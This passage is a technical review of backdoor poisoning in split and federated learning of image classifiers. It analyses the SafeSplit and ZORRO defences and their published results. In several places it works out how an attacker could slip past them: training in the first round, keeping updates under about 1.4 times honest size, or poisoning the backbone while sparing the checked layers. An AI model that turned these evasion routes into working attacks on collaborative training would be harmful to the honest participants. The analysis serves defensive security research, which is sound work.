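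They then continued clean training from the last of these copies, and the backdoor weakened only slowly. It also became more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off, but this soon became rarer. They note that this favours early poisoning, because the backdoor becomes harder to detect. However, their earliest starting point was already a quarter of the way through training, so they did not test poisoning an untrained model, which is what a malicious first client would receive.

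### Early damage that later training does not repair

Research on critical learning periods gives the best reason to think that early training has lasting effects. In *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, Yan, Wang and Li (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 64 simulated clients, 12 of them chosen at random in each round. At first, each client used only part of its data. After a set number of rounds, all clients switched to their full data.

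If the switch had not happened by about round 20, final accuracy stayed lower however long training continued. The effect was stronger when clients had started with a smaller share of their data. It also appeared when the learning rate was constant, so a falling learning rate cannot fully explain it.

Yan and colleagues connect this to Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameters affects the model's output. Fisher information rose sharply early in training, along with accuracy, then fell as accuracy levelled off. In their account, the model is most receptive to the data during that early rise.

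Lead author Gang Yan later applied the idea to attacks, with Wang and other colleagues, in *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (2024). Their attacker identified the critical period from the size of the gradients, and used twice the usual number of malicious clients during that period and half the usual number afterwards. This reduced the model's accuracy up to 6.85 times as much as the same attack with a constant number of malicious clients, while using fewer of them on average.

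Both studies used parallel training, and neither involved a backdoor. The first withheld honest data, and the second tried to make the model worse in general. The 2024 attackers also kept attacking after the critical period, at reduced strength. The results therefore support only the claim that an early attacker may be able to do lasting harm to accuracy. Early backdoors could still disappear quickly, because a network can retain the general effects of poor early training while losing a particular association between a trigger and a label.

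### More poison can leave less behind

*SafeSplit* has one result from sequential training that bears on how well a backdoor survives honest turns. Rieger and colleagues varied how much of the malicious clients' data was poisoned. These are their results with no defence:

| Poisoned share of attackers' data | Backdoor accuracy | Main task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 88.7% | 67.9% |
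| 75% | 59.3% | 66.6% |
| 100% | 24.0% | 51.0% |

Half-poisoned data worked far better than fully poisoned data. Rieger and colleagues suggest that when all of a client's data are poisoned, almost all of its labels are the attacker's target label, so the model overfits to that label and honest clients can easily reverse the change. A mixture of clean and poisoned data would teach the model when to apply the backdoor and when to behave normally, leaving less for honest training to correct.

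This explanation is plausible, but the paper offers it only as a possible reason. The table gives the backdoor accuracy of the resulting model, not how it changed from one turn to the next. The last row also fits the explanation poorly, because main task accuracy fell to 51.0%, and it should have recovered if honest clients had easily undone the damage. Perhaps they removed the backdoor more thoroughly than the general damage, or the backdoor never worked well.

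A malicious first client probably needs to include plenty of clean data in its training set. An untrained model can't tell cars from birds, so the attacker has to teach it the ordinary task as well as the exception.

### What position is worth when nobody is checking

If the model passes through each client only once, every other client trains after the first. The evidence suggests that the first turn is usually a bad time to plant a backdoor. A backdoor with a well-chosen trigger might survive, but a later attacker could use the same trigger, and fewer honest clients would train afterward.

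In cyclic training, the attacker gets a new turn every cycle. *Neurotoxin* (2022) says that even a strong attacker in an undefended system has to keep taking part to maintain a backdoor, because each honest round may erase it. In parallel training with random selection, the attacker may wait many rounds for another turn, whereas a lone attacker in a ten-client cycle can repair the backdoor after every nine honest turns.

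This makes the attacker's place in the cycle matter much less. Suppose ten clients train for 50 cycles, or 500 turns. The first client trains on turns 1, 11, 21 and so on to 491, and the last on turns 10, 20, 30 and so on to 500. Nine other clients train between each client's turns. The first and last clients differ in that the first starts with an untrained model and the last has the final turn before training ends.

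The first client's final turn, turn 491, probably matters more than its first. If each honest turn removed 10% of a backdoor's strength, a backdoor renewed on turn 491 would have 39% of its strength left after the nine remaining turns. At 1% per turn, it would have 91% left. The first client's disadvantage therefore depends mainly on how quickly the backdoor fades over those nine turns, and hardly at all on what the client did in turn 1.

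None of these experiments compared the same malicious client in first and last place in sequential training, so nobody has measured this disadvantage. But without a defence, an attacker who wants a backdoor should generally prefer a late turn, unless the learning rate has become too small by then. An attacker who wants to lower the model's accuracy has a better reason to start early. For a backdoor, the main advantage of going first appears only when a defence starts comparing models, because the attacker's model may then be one of its reference models.

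## SafeSplit: judging each model against a majority that may not exist yet

Rieger and colleagues designed SafeSplit to stop malicious clients from planting backdoors in U-shaped split learning. After each client's turn, the server compares that client's changes to the backbone with those other clients made. If the client's changes look unusual, the server discards them, and the next client starts from an earlier model.

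The comparison only works if most of the changes come from honest clients. This is true over a full cycle, because SafeSplit assumes that the attacker controls at most four clients out of ten. But at the start of training the server has received changes from only a few clients, and all of them may be malicious.

### One check after every turn

Let N be the number of clients, B_0 the initial backbone and B_t the backbone after turn t. The server stores the last N backbones. After each turn, it does three things:

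1. It gives every stored backbone a frequency score and a rotation score. Both measure how much that turn's change differs from the changes in other turns.
2. For each score, it picks out the N/2 + 1 backbones with the lowest values. With ten clients, that is six of the ten.
3. It works backwards from the newest backbone until it finds one that is in both groups. The next client trains from that one.

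Suppose ten clients take turns training and turn 23 has just finished, so the server holds B_14 to B_23. B_23 has the third-lowest rotation score but the eighth-lowest frequency score, so it fails because it isn't among the six lowest on both. B_22 is, so the server performs a rollback: the next client starts from B_22, and the work of turn 23 is lost. SafeSplit doesn't ban the client whose work it discarded, so an honest client that fails the check by mistake gets another chance in the next cycle.

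The server has no access to the heads and tails. Each client signs its own head and tail and passes them on with those of earlier clients. The server then indicates to the next client which pair belongs to the chosen backbone.

The number N/2 + 1 comes from the limit on attackers. If at most four of ten clients are malicious, at least six are honest, so the six lowest scores could all belong to honest clients. Any two groups of six among the ten backbones share at least two members, so the server always finds a backbone that passes.

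Ranking excludes honest backbones even when nobody is attacking, because four of the ten still fall outside each group. If an honest client's two ranks were random and unrelated, its backbone would pass only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The actual harm seems smaller than that suggests, since SafeSplit lowered main-task accuracy from 69.3% to 66.6% in attack-free runs of 50 rounds.

### The frequency score

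The frequency score uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad trends across the grid, and high frequencies fine detail. For example, if four changes to a network's weights form the row 1, 1, 1, 1, the DCT puts the row entirely into the lowest frequency, whereas it puts 1, −1, 1, −1 mostly into the highest.

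For an update arranged as a grid U with P rows and Q columns, the strength of the pattern with frequencies k and l is

X(k,l) = a_k a_l Σ_m Σ_n U(m,n) cos(kπ(2m+1)/2P) cos(lπ(2n+1)/2Q)

where m and n run over the rows and columns, and a_k and a_l are fixed scaling factors. SafeSplit keeps only the low-frequency part of each update:

S_t = DCT_low(B_t − B_(t−1))

It then measures the distance between every pair of these, d(t,i) = ‖S_t − S_i‖, and adds up the smallest ones for each backbone:

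E_t = the sum of the N/2 + 1 smallest values of d(t,i)

In the printed algorithm, the smallest distance is always the zero distance between an update and itself, so with ten clients, E_t is the total distance to the five nearest other updates. Leaving out the distant updates stops an attacker from raising the honest clients' scores by submitting a very different model.

SafeSplit examines low frequencies because, according to Rieger and colleagues, they change most when a network learns something new, while high frequencies change more as training nears its end. A client that plants a backdoor has to teach the model new behaviour that contradicts the old, so its update should stand out at low frequencies.

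The earlier research does not fully support this reasoning, because it studied how sharply a network's output varies as its input changes, while SafeSplit applies the idea to the network's weights. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, and rearranging them would change the DCT without changing what the network does. The comparison still makes sense within one training run, where the order stays fixed, but test results support the score more than that research does.

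### The rotation score

The second score is meant to measure changes in the direction of the weights rather than their size. This should help against a client that changes its learning rate to make its update look ordinary.

The formula in the conference paper took the angle between two successive backbones, using the arccosine. Rieger and colleagues later corrected this, explaining that they had written "arccos" instead of "arctan" by accident. The corrected method is quite different, because it computes an angle for every weight:

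1. Arrange the backbone's weights as a grid and compute the mean of each row and each column.
2. Multiply each weight by its row mean to get a coordinate x, and by its column mean to get a coordinate y.
3. Compute the angle θ of the point (x, y), measured from the x-axis.
4. Subtract the same weight's angle after the previous turn, and divide by 2π to express the difference as a fraction of a full circle: RD = (θ_t − θ_(t−1))/2π.
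5. Compare these values with those of the other backbones by adding up the absolute differences, R_i = Σ_j |RD_i − RD_j|. As with the frequency score, the algorithm counts only the nearest N/2 + 1.

For example, a weight of 0.4 whose row and column means are both 0.3 gives the point (0.12, 0.12), at an angle of 45°. If the next client's training lowers the column mean to 0.1 but leaves the weight and row mean unchanged, the point moves to (0.12, 0.04) and the angle falls to about 18°, a change of about 7% of a full circle.

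The weight multiplies both coordinates, so its size cancels out when the server computes the angle, and only its sign and the two means matter. The score is therefore insensitive to scaling the whole backbone up or down, as intended. It is also a much coarser summary of the backbone than the word "rotation" suggests. A client could change many individual weights without affecting the score, as long as the signs and the row and column means stayed the same. The frequency score might still catch such a client.

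### How well it worked

Rieger and colleagues tested SafeSplit on five image datasets, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They usually used ten clients, two of them malicious. In most tests, a fifth of each client's images came from a single class and the rest from all classes.

| Images | Trigger | BA, no defence | BA, SafeSplit | MA, no defence | MA, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
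| CIFAR-10 | Striped background | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rectangle | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST | Rectangle | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rectangle | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Rectangle | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| GTSRB | Rectangle | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

Small differences between BA values near zero mean little. In one check, an unattacked CIFAR-10 model labelled 10.5% of images containing a rectangle as birds, partly because the rectangle hid some of the object.

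On CIFAR-10 with the striped background, BA also stayed at 0% when the clients' data was more or less similar, when the number of clients varied, and when the share of malicious clients rose to 40%. It stayed at 0% for three other networks too, although main-task accuracy for one of them, VGG11, fell from 49.7% to 43.0%.

They also tried attackers who knew about the defence. These attackers trained with a combined loss:

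L = α L_class + (1 − α) L_ano

L_class measures how well the model does on the attacker's training data, including the backdoor, and L_ano measures how suspicious the model is by SafeSplit's measures. α sets the balance between them. Some of these attackers knew the server's backbone, which real clients would not. BA was 0% whether they tried to evade the rotation score, the frequency score or both. When they tried to evade the frequency score, SafeSplit caught them with α close to 1, and they failed to plant a backdoor with α close to 0. Values near 0.5 scrambled the model, which SafeSplit also detected.

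Another attacker tried to put the backdoor only in the tail, which the server can't inspect. The attack failed even without a defence, which supports the decision to check only the backbone.

These attackers changed what they trained the model to do. None of them changed when they trained.

FreqFed, which clusters updates by their low frequencies, is the most informative of the three defences from parallel training that failed to stop the backdoor. Rieger and colleagues also gave it SafeSplit's rollback, so its failure suggests that low frequencies and a rollback aren't enough without a good rule for choosing among the models. The clients' data was less similar in that comparison, with 40% of each client's images from one class. But the researchers don't report SafeSplit's backdoor accuracy when it uses only one of its two scores, so it is hard to say how much the rotation score contributes.

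ZORRO, which shares four authors with SafeSplit, adapted SafeSplit's frequency comparison to its own short queue of models. The adapted version lowered BA from 80.41% to 12.22%, but it also lowered MA from 70.95% to 61.51% and passed over the newest honest model 86% of the time. This cut-down version had only a few models to compare, so the result doesn't show how well the full method works. It does suggest that comparing updates with one another works poorly when there are few of them, as in SafeSplit's first round.

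### The first round with ten clients

In their conference slides, Rieger and colleagues list the lack of other clients' updates for comparison as a difficulty of split learning. SafeSplit instead compares backbones from the last N turns, but there are fewer than N in the first round.

The printed algorithm does not fully cover this case. After turn t, it scores the backbones from turn t − N + 1 to turn t, so with ten clients it would score turns −6 to 3 after turn 3. The analysis below assumes the simplest solution, which is to score only the backbones that exist. This analysis is based on a reading of the algorithm, not on a reported experiment.

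Other solutions would also have problems. If the server filled the gaps with copies of the initial model, those copies would all show zero change, and the first real update would look like an outlier. If the server skipped the check until every client had trained, it would accept every first-round update unchecked.

With ten clients, a backbone passes if it is among the six lowest on both scores. Until a seventh backbone exists, every backbone is among the six lowest, so all of them pass regardless of the scores the server computes.

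Suppose that four of the ten clients are malicious and train first. The table shows the rest of the round. Its last two columns give frequency scores in an idealised case, where two updates are a distance of 1 apart if they are the same kind (both malicious or both honest) and 2 apart otherwise.

| After turn | Malicious and honest backbones | Backbones outside the lowest six on each score | Earliest backbone a rollback could reach | Frequency score, malicious | Frequency score, honest |
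|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 and 2 | 0 | No rollback possible | 7 | 9 |
| 7 | 4 and 3 | 1 | B_5 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 2 | B_4 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 and 5 | 3 | B_3 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 and 6 | 4 | B_2 | 7 | 5 |

After turn 7, the five nearest neighbours of an honest update are two honest updates and three malicious ones, so it scores 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. A malicious update has three malicious neighbours and two honest ones, so it scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. The first backbone to fail the frequency check is therefore an honest one. Honest and malicious updates tie after turn 8, and the honest clients have the advantage from turn 9.

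Real updates won't form two such neat groups. The first client changes an untrained network a lot, so its update may look unusual even if the client is honest. The attacker's clients may also have different data, which would make their updates less alike, although the clients could coordinate to keep their updates similar.

The fourth column doesn't depend on these distances. It shows the furthest back the server could go, which happens when the two scores rule out entirely different backbones and those are the newest ones. Even then, the backbone it reaches has been through at least two malicious turns.

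No rollback can undo the first client's first turn, because the search for an acceptable backbone goes back only to turn 1 and excludes the initial model, B_0. Client 2 has to start from B_1, and every later client starts from a model descended from it, even when the first client is the only attacker.

Extending the search to B_0 would be a small change to the algorithm, but the server would still need a reason to go back that far. No participant trained B_0, so it has no update to score. If the server treated its update as zero, B_0 would look different from every other model.

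Attackers who don't train first also benefit, because any malicious client in the first six places gets past the check on its first turn. With two attackers among ten clients in a random order, at least one is in the first six places 87% of the time. An attacker who goes first has two more advantages, since no honest training comes before its own and no rollback can return to a point before its turn.

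### An honest update can carry a backdoor

By turn 9 or 10, the scores may identify all the malicious updates, but this no longer helps much because the honest clients have already trained on top of them.

Both scores measure what changed during a turn. If client 5 receives a model with a backdoor and trains it honestly, the change may look normal, but the resulting model can still contain the backdoor. In the example above, B_10 descends from all four malicious turns, yet the server would probably accept it at the end of the round because client 10 is honest and its update resembles those of five other honest clients.

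Rieger and colleagues recognise that honest clients can inherit a backdoor, so they check the model after every turn instead of at the end of a round. This lets the server catch a poisoned model before the next client builds on it. If every check works, each client starts from a clean model, and a clean update leaves it clean. The argument has the same form as Gupta and Raskar's proof that split learning matches ordinary training, and the same weak point, because it needs a clean model to start from.

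The expectation that a backdoor will stand out has the same weakness. Rieger and colleagues describe a backdoor entering a model "trained on benign data in advance by earlier clients", but a malicious first client doesn't receive such a model.

### What the experiments covered

Rieger and colleagues don't report where the malicious clients stood in the training order, or any test in which they trained first. They say the attack-free runs started from a random model. For CIFAR-100, they used a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and replaced its final layer. They don't name the starting model for the other attack experiments.

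The SafeSplit experiments must have handled the first round somehow. The paper's timing results cover 50 rounds but exclude measurements taken before every client had supplied a model. With five clients, this left 245 of 250 measurements, so exactly one round was excluded. The paper doesn't explain what the defence did during that round, and it has no link to code that would show this.

The results do contain some indirect evidence in SafeSplit's favour. In the runs with 40% malicious clients, at least one of the four attackers must have been among the first six of the ten clients to train, unless the attackers held the last four places. If the reading above is right, at least one malicious turn therefore probably went unchecked, yet BA was still 0% at the end. Either the program handled the first round in a way that the paper doesn't describe, or later training removed the backdoor.

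This doesn't settle the case where malicious clients train first. If honest clients had trained before the attackers, the model had already learned something that the backdoor had to overwrite. Final BA also doesn't measure what happened earlier in training. Putting the attackers in the first four places and measuring BA after every turn would show whether the model learned the backdoor and how long it lasted.

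### Does an honest majority repair the damage later?

From turn 10 onwards, the server always holds one backbone from each client. At least six of the ten are from honest clients, so SafeSplit can compare new backdoor attempts against an honest majority, as it was designed to do. If the server rejects these attempts, the attacker can no longer renew its backdoor in each cycle, as it could without a defence, and the backdoor from the first round has to survive honest training until the end.

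How likely that is depends on how fast the backdoor fades. In 50 rounds with six honest clients, about 300 honest turns follow the attackers' first ones. If each honest turn removed 1% of the backdoor's remaining strength, about 5% would be left at the end, compared with about 74% if each removed 0.1%. The timing experiments in the previous section suggest that early backdoors often fade quickly, so this is a serious reply, and it may explain why SafeSplit's final results are so good.

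But even with an honest majority in the window, the stored models may not be clean. The server keeps only the last N backbones, all of which build on the first round's training, and SafeSplit never rechecks the early turns. If a backdoor planted in those turns is still there, a rollback replaces one backdoored model with another.

An attacker may also be able to keep an existing backdoor alive without being noticed. SafeSplit looks for the large change needed to overwrite honest behaviour. Once the model gives the attacker's label for triggered images, the malicious client's loss on them is low, so training makes only a small correction and the update might look much like an honest one. Nobody has reported testing this against SafeSplit, but it would be a natural next step for an attacker who had got through the first round.

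Assuming an honest majority doesn't rule any of this out, because the assumption only limits the attacker's share of the total. Four malicious clients out of ten are a minority over the whole cycle, but by training first they can supply every model the server has seen by the end of turn 4. The assumption is common. *SecureSplit* (2026), a later defence that filters the data clients send to the server during training, similarly assumes that most training data are not poisoned, because an attacker who poisoned most of them would be easy to detect.

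## ZORRO: a short queue that must contain one honest model

Unlike SafeSplit, ZORRO does not need an honest majority. Sheybani and colleagues have the clients do the checking themselves as they pass along a short queue of recent models, usually three. Each client in turn adds its own model, drops the one that looks most suspicious, and proves that it followed the rules. In principle, the queue needs only one clean model, meaning one without a backdoor.

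ZORRO can work with only one honest update in the queue because it scores each update by its own size. If the honest update has a low score, ZORRO can choose it over any number of malicious ones with high scores. SafeSplit instead measures how far each update lies from the others, so honest updates have to outnumber malicious ones.

### One client's turn

Let k be the length of the queue. A client's turn goes like this:

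1. The client receives k checkpoints from the previous client, along with the update that produced each one. A checkpoint here is only a head and a tail, because the backbones stay on the server. The client also receives a pointer to the best checkpoint.
2. It checks the previous client's proof and compares the checkpoints with their hashes, which it gets from the server. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the data changes.
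3. It tells the server which backbone belongs to the best checkpoint, and trains from there in the usual way.
4. It adds its own model to the queue, which now holds k + 1, and computes a low-frequency score for every update.
5. It drops the model with the highest score, after an adjustment that favours newer models.
6. It moves the pointer to the remaining model with the lowest adjusted score.
7. It gives the server the hashes of its new model and update, and proves to both the server and the next client that it scored, dropped and selected models correctly.
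8. It passes the k remaining checkpoints, their updates and the pointer to the next client.

To compute a score, the client arranges the changes to the head and tail as a square grid of width n and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which SafeSplit applies to the backbone. It keeps the low frequencies and adds up their absolute values:

s = Σ |X(u,v)|, over all frequencies with u + v < n/2

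For ResNet-18, the head and tail together have 14,666 parameters. These fit into a 122 × 122 grid, and the score uses 1,891 of the grid's 14,884 frequencies. As in SafeSplit, the reasoning is that a backdoor has to overwrite honest behaviour, which should cause large changes at low frequencies.

The queue is short partly for privacy, because a longer one would let more participants see each client's head and tail. A longer queue would also give every client more models to score.

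### How β decides which model stays

If clients simply dropped the model with the highest score and trained from the one with the lowest, training could stall. The model with the smallest update would never have the highest score, so it would stay in the queue, and the pointer would stay on it until some client made an even smaller update. ZORRO therefore favours newer models through a setting called β, normally 0.7. The client divides the oldest model's score by β and multiplies the newest model's score by β.

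The client drops the newest model only if its adjusted score is the highest of all. Against the oldest model, this means

0.7 × s_new > s_old / 0.7, so s_new > 2.04 × s_old

and against each model in between,

0.7 × s_new > s_mid, so s_new > 1.43 × s_mid

Suppose the three earlier models all have a raw score of 100. The table shows what happens to a fourth.

| Newest model's raw score | Adjusted scores, from oldest to newest | Dropped | Pointer moves to |
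|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 143, 100, 100, 84 | Oldest | Newest |
| 170 | 143, 100, 100, 119 | Oldest | A model in between |
| 250 | 143, 100, 100, 175 | Newest | A model in between |

With a score of 170, the new model stays in the queue but nobody trains from it. On the next turn it is no longer the newest, so its score counts in full. If the next client's update again scores 100, that client drops the 170 model.

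These thresholds come from the paper's detection algorithm. The workflow diagram and the algorithm for the proof use a stricter rule, which leaves the newest score unadjusted when the client decides what to drop. Under that rule, the client drops the newest model if its score exceeds 1.43 times the oldest score and each of the other scores, so it would drop the 170 model immediately. The paper doesn't explain the difference or state which rule its experiments used.

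Both rules give an attacker the same margin for taking the pointer. In this example, the next client trains from the newest model if its raw score is below about 143, so a malicious update can be over 40% larger than the honest ones and still take the pointer.

### What the proof guarantees

A malicious client could skip the check or lie about the scores. ZORRO prevents this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Here the secret data are the heads and tails, which the clients may not show to the server. *Wolverine* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the proof system that ZORRO uses. The two sides exchange messages during the proof, which keeps the prover's work manageable, but only those two sides can verify the result.

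A valid proof shows that the client used the models matching the published hashes, computed their scores correctly, dropped the model with the highest adjusted score and moved the pointer to the one with the lowest. The client has to convince the server as well as the next client, because the next client could be an accomplice who accepts a bad proof or an attacker who rejects a good one.

The DCT is the most expensive part to prove. For a grid M, it amounts to the matrix product D = C M Cᵀ, where C is a fixed table of cosines. Instead of repeating this product inside the proof, the client answers a random test. The verifier picks a random vector r, and the client proves that

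D r = C (M (Cᵀ r))

If D is wrong, the two sides are unlikely to match, and repeating the test makes an undetected error even less likely. For ResNet-18, the full product takes about 3.6 million multiplications and the test about 60,000. Sheybani and colleagues found the test to be about 100 times faster in practice. With a million parameters on the client's side, their defence adds less than ten seconds.

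A failed proof also identifies the client responsible, so the others can exclude it. Sheybani and colleagues argue that an attacker must therefore either drop its own poisoned model or break the rules and expose itself. But this holds only if the poisoned model gets a high score. An attacker whose update scores low can follow every rule and pass on its backdoor with a valid proof.

### What the proof leaves open

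According to the paper's abstract, the proofs attest to "the benign nature" of the clients' models. This claim is too strong, because a proof can show only that a client ran the check correctly, and the check can be wrong. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for a parallel training system in which the server proves that it filtered the clients' updates as agreed. The server cannot depart from this procedure undetected, but the filter limits malicious updates only "under its assumptions".

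A stronger proof would cover the training itself. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes existing proofs that a model was trained correctly on a dataset that the trainer committed to beforehand. Such a proof would stop a client from inventing an update, but the client could still commit to poisoned data and train on it correctly.

In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), a customer sends its own data to a cloud company and wants to know whether the company added a backdoor. Evidence that the company used those data and followed the training procedure answers that question. In collaborative training, however, the suspect supplies the data, and the other clients aren't allowed to see them.

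ZORRO also checks only the head and tail of the network, which contain 0.13% of ResNet-18's parameters, and leaves the backbone unchecked. A malicious client could send gradients that teach the backbone a backdoor while barely changing its own head and tail. Its score would then be close to zero, so the pointer would move to its model and might stay there. This is an inference from the printed protocol, and Sheybani and colleagues report no test of it. They note that a server-side defence such as SafeSplit could run alongside ZORRO to inspect the backbone.

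In the nearest experiment, attackers changed their learning rate, which affects the size of their updates. Backdoor accuracy was still only 3.35% at a rate of 0.0001. However, a lower rate also weakens the attacker's training of its own layers, so this is a milder test than poisoning the backbone while deliberately sparing the head and tail.

### The argument by induction

Sheybani and colleagues argue that the queue always contains a clean model if it starts with one. Suppose the queue contains at least one clean model at the start of a turn. The client adds one model and drops one. If the new model is poisoned, the client drops it because of its high score, so the clean model stays. If the new model is clean, the queue has at least two clean models, so at least one remains after the drop. The next client therefore receives at least one clean model, and the same argument applies to its turn.

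The argument fails if the first clients are all malicious. With k = 3, three attackers in a row can fill the queue. The fourth client may be honest, but it can inherit the backdoor from the model it starts with. If its update gets the highest score because the update counteracts the backdoor, the client must drop its own model and prove that it did so correctly.

If the queue starts empty, one malicious first client may be enough to defeat ZORRO, because everyone after it builds on its model. Putting the untrained model in the queue wouldn't solve this. Its natural score is zero, and under the printed rules the pointer would stay permanently on a model with that score, so every client would start again from the untrained model.

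The step from one turn to the next has a different weakness, because it assumes that clients reliably drop poisoned newcomers. A single mistake can be enough if the poisoned model also takes the pointer. Take the earlier example, with three clean models scoring 100, and suppose an attacker's update scores 140:

- On the attacker's turn, the adjusted scores are 143, 100, 100 and 98. The attacker drops the oldest clean model, and the pointer moves to the poisoned one.
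- The next client is honest and its update scores 100, but it trained from the poisoned model. It drops another clean model, whose adjusted score is 143, and the pointer moves to its own model.
- A second honest client does the same and drops the last clean model.

All three remaining models descend from the attacker's. The stricter dropping rule gives the same result, because 140 is still below 143. The honest clients' training may weaken the backdoor, but the queue no longer contains a model from before the attack.

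Detection may also become harder as training goes on. *Secure-CHG* (2026) reports that in parallel training, honest and malicious updates both shrink and become more alike as the model settles. In its test with 20% malicious clients, MultiKrum, a version of the distance-based defence Krum, collapsed after about 20 rounds. ZORRO compares the sizes of recent updates, so it can still work when they all shrink together and has trouble only if the malicious ones stop being clearly larger. In the one CIFAR-10 run whose scores Sheybani and colleagues plot, the poisoned updates remained clearly larger throughout, even without the adjustment for β.

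### Results with two attackers among ten clients

In the standard experiment, ten clients trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with two malicious clients in random positions. The attackers poisoned three quarters of their data. A fifth of each client's images came from one class and the rest from all classes. Training began from a model that had already had three rounds of honest training. Each result is an average of three runs.

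The last column shows the poisoned removal rate, which is the share of turns in which the client dropped a poisoned model, counting only turns when the queue contained one it could drop.

| Data and network | BA, no defence | BA, ZORRO | MA, no attack | MA, ZORRO | Poisoned removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.29% | 4.45% | 74.63% | 73.02% | 86.10% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 98.61% | 5.23% | 67.14% | 65.35% | 80.09% |
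| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 99.98% | 4.82% | 69.55% | 67.20% | 55.48% |
| CIFAR-10, MicronNet | 99.51% | 5.64% | 68.85% | 68.01% | 55.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 100.00% | 1.38% | 86.65% | 86.22% | 58.81% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 100.00% | 36.99% | 99.29% | 99.25% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet52 | 99.98% | 0.30% | 57.11% | 55.86% | 100.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet52 | 99.96% | 0.07% | 66.36% | 66.90% | 94.10% |

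The last two rows used 100 clients instead of ten. Sheybani and colleagues also compare ZORRO with an imaginary perfect defence that knows which models are poisoned and always continues from the newest clean one. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, backdoor accuracy was 3.30% with that defence and 4.45% with ZORRO, so ZORRO came close to the best possible result.

Other experiments with the same settings give 80.41% without a defence and 3.16% with ZORRO. The researchers attribute the differences to the software versions on the two servers they used. The undefended results differ by almost 13 points, which suggests that the attack's strength depends a lot on chance. ZORRO's results were steadier when the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds on each server.

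ZORRO probably didn't fail on MNIST, even though the final model in one of the three runs labelled every triggered image as the attacker wanted. In that run, the clients had removed every poisoned model immediately. The researchers also trained three models with no attackers and added the trigger, a white rectangle in the corner, to test images of every digit. Each model gave all of these images the same label, but the label differed between models. MNIST digits always sit in the centre on a black background, so the models had never learned how to treat something white in the corner. If each of the ten digits is equally likely to become that label, the chance that it matches the attacker's target in at least one of three runs is about 27%.

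### Why a low removal rate can still mean a low backdoor accuracy

A poisoned model can stay in the queue without anyone training from it, which partly explains how a removal rate of 55% can occur alongside a backdoor accuracy near 5%. In the example with a score of 170, the attacker's model survives one turn and the next client drops it. The queue therefore contains a poisoned model on two turns and loses it on one, so the removal rate is 50% even though the backdoor never reaches another client.

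The experiments with different attacks suggest that this happened. Six variants, including attackers who poisoned 25%, 50% or all of their data, ended with exactly the same backdoor accuracy (3.16%) and main-task accuracy (73.51%), although their removal rates ranged from 88.17% to 99.71%. Most likely, the honest clients trained the same sequence of models each time, and the poisoned models never received the pointer.

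The length of the queue supports this too. These results come from the same standard setting:

| Queue length k | MA | BA | Newest clean model passed over | Poisoned removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.10% | 35.43% | 0.00% | 87.55% |
| 2 | 73.75% | 2.82% | 0.00% | 91.91% |
| 3 | 73.51% | 3.16% | 3.01% | 94.66% |
| 10 | 69.91% | 4.99% | 13.19% | 80.98% |
| 40 | 58.99% | 4.84% | 17.61% | 91.68% |

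With k = 1, only one model is left after the client drops the other, so the next client has to train from it. If the client keeps a new model that is poisoned, the backdoor spreads immediately. Increasing k to 2 barely changes the removal rate but lowers backdoor accuracy from 35.43% to 2.82%, because the pointer can now select between two models.

Sheybani and colleagues chose k = 3, although k = 2 did slightly better and matched the perfect defence in both kinds of accuracy. They expect a longer queue to protect better against coordinated attackers, but this test couldn't show that benefit because it had only two attackers. Longer queues clearly made the model worse at its main task, because clients more often went back to older models.

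Removal rates alone therefore don't show that the inductive step fails in practice, but they do show that ZORRO didn't achieve these results as the paper argues, by having clients drop every poisoned newcomer. In many runs, the pointer must have avoided poisoned models, or honest training must have overwritten any poisoning that got through. Sheybani and colleagues suggest the second explanation for small manipulations.

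### How sensitive the defence is to β and to the attack

The choice of β matters more than the choice of k. With β = 0.5, a client drops the newest model only if its score exceeds four times the oldest model's score and twice the others'. The removal rate for poisoned models fell to 54.33%, and backdoor accuracy rose to 34.94%. With β = 1, which makes no adjustment, clients removed every poisoned model but also passed over the newest clean model 89.73% of the time. Training stalled, which β is meant to prevent, and main-task accuracy fell to 23.58%.

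The paper reports only these two values besides 0.7, so it doesn't show how wide the safe range is. The right value depends on how much larger malicious updates are than honest ones, which a real consortium wouldn't know in advance. Honest clients with unusual data could also make large updates. But ZORRO kept backdoor accuracy to 2.78% when 60% of each client's data came from one class. Main-task accuracy was only 36.21% in that test, but the perfect defence did no better.

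Several attackers tried to avoid detection. One added noise to disguise its updates and reached a backdoor accuracy of 6.20%. Another attack used no artificial trigger and taught the model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Its backdoor accuracy was 95% without a defence and 1.27% with ZORRO.

The most relevant test used an attack that added a penalty for suspicious frequencies to its training. Its results match those of the ordinary attack to two decimal places in all four reported measures, including the removal rate, even though the penalty should have made it harder to detect. The penalty seems to have made no difference to which models the clients dropped, so the test gives little information about an attacker that does lower its score. An attacker who knows that β is 0.7 could aim for an update less than about 1.4 times the size of recent honest ones.

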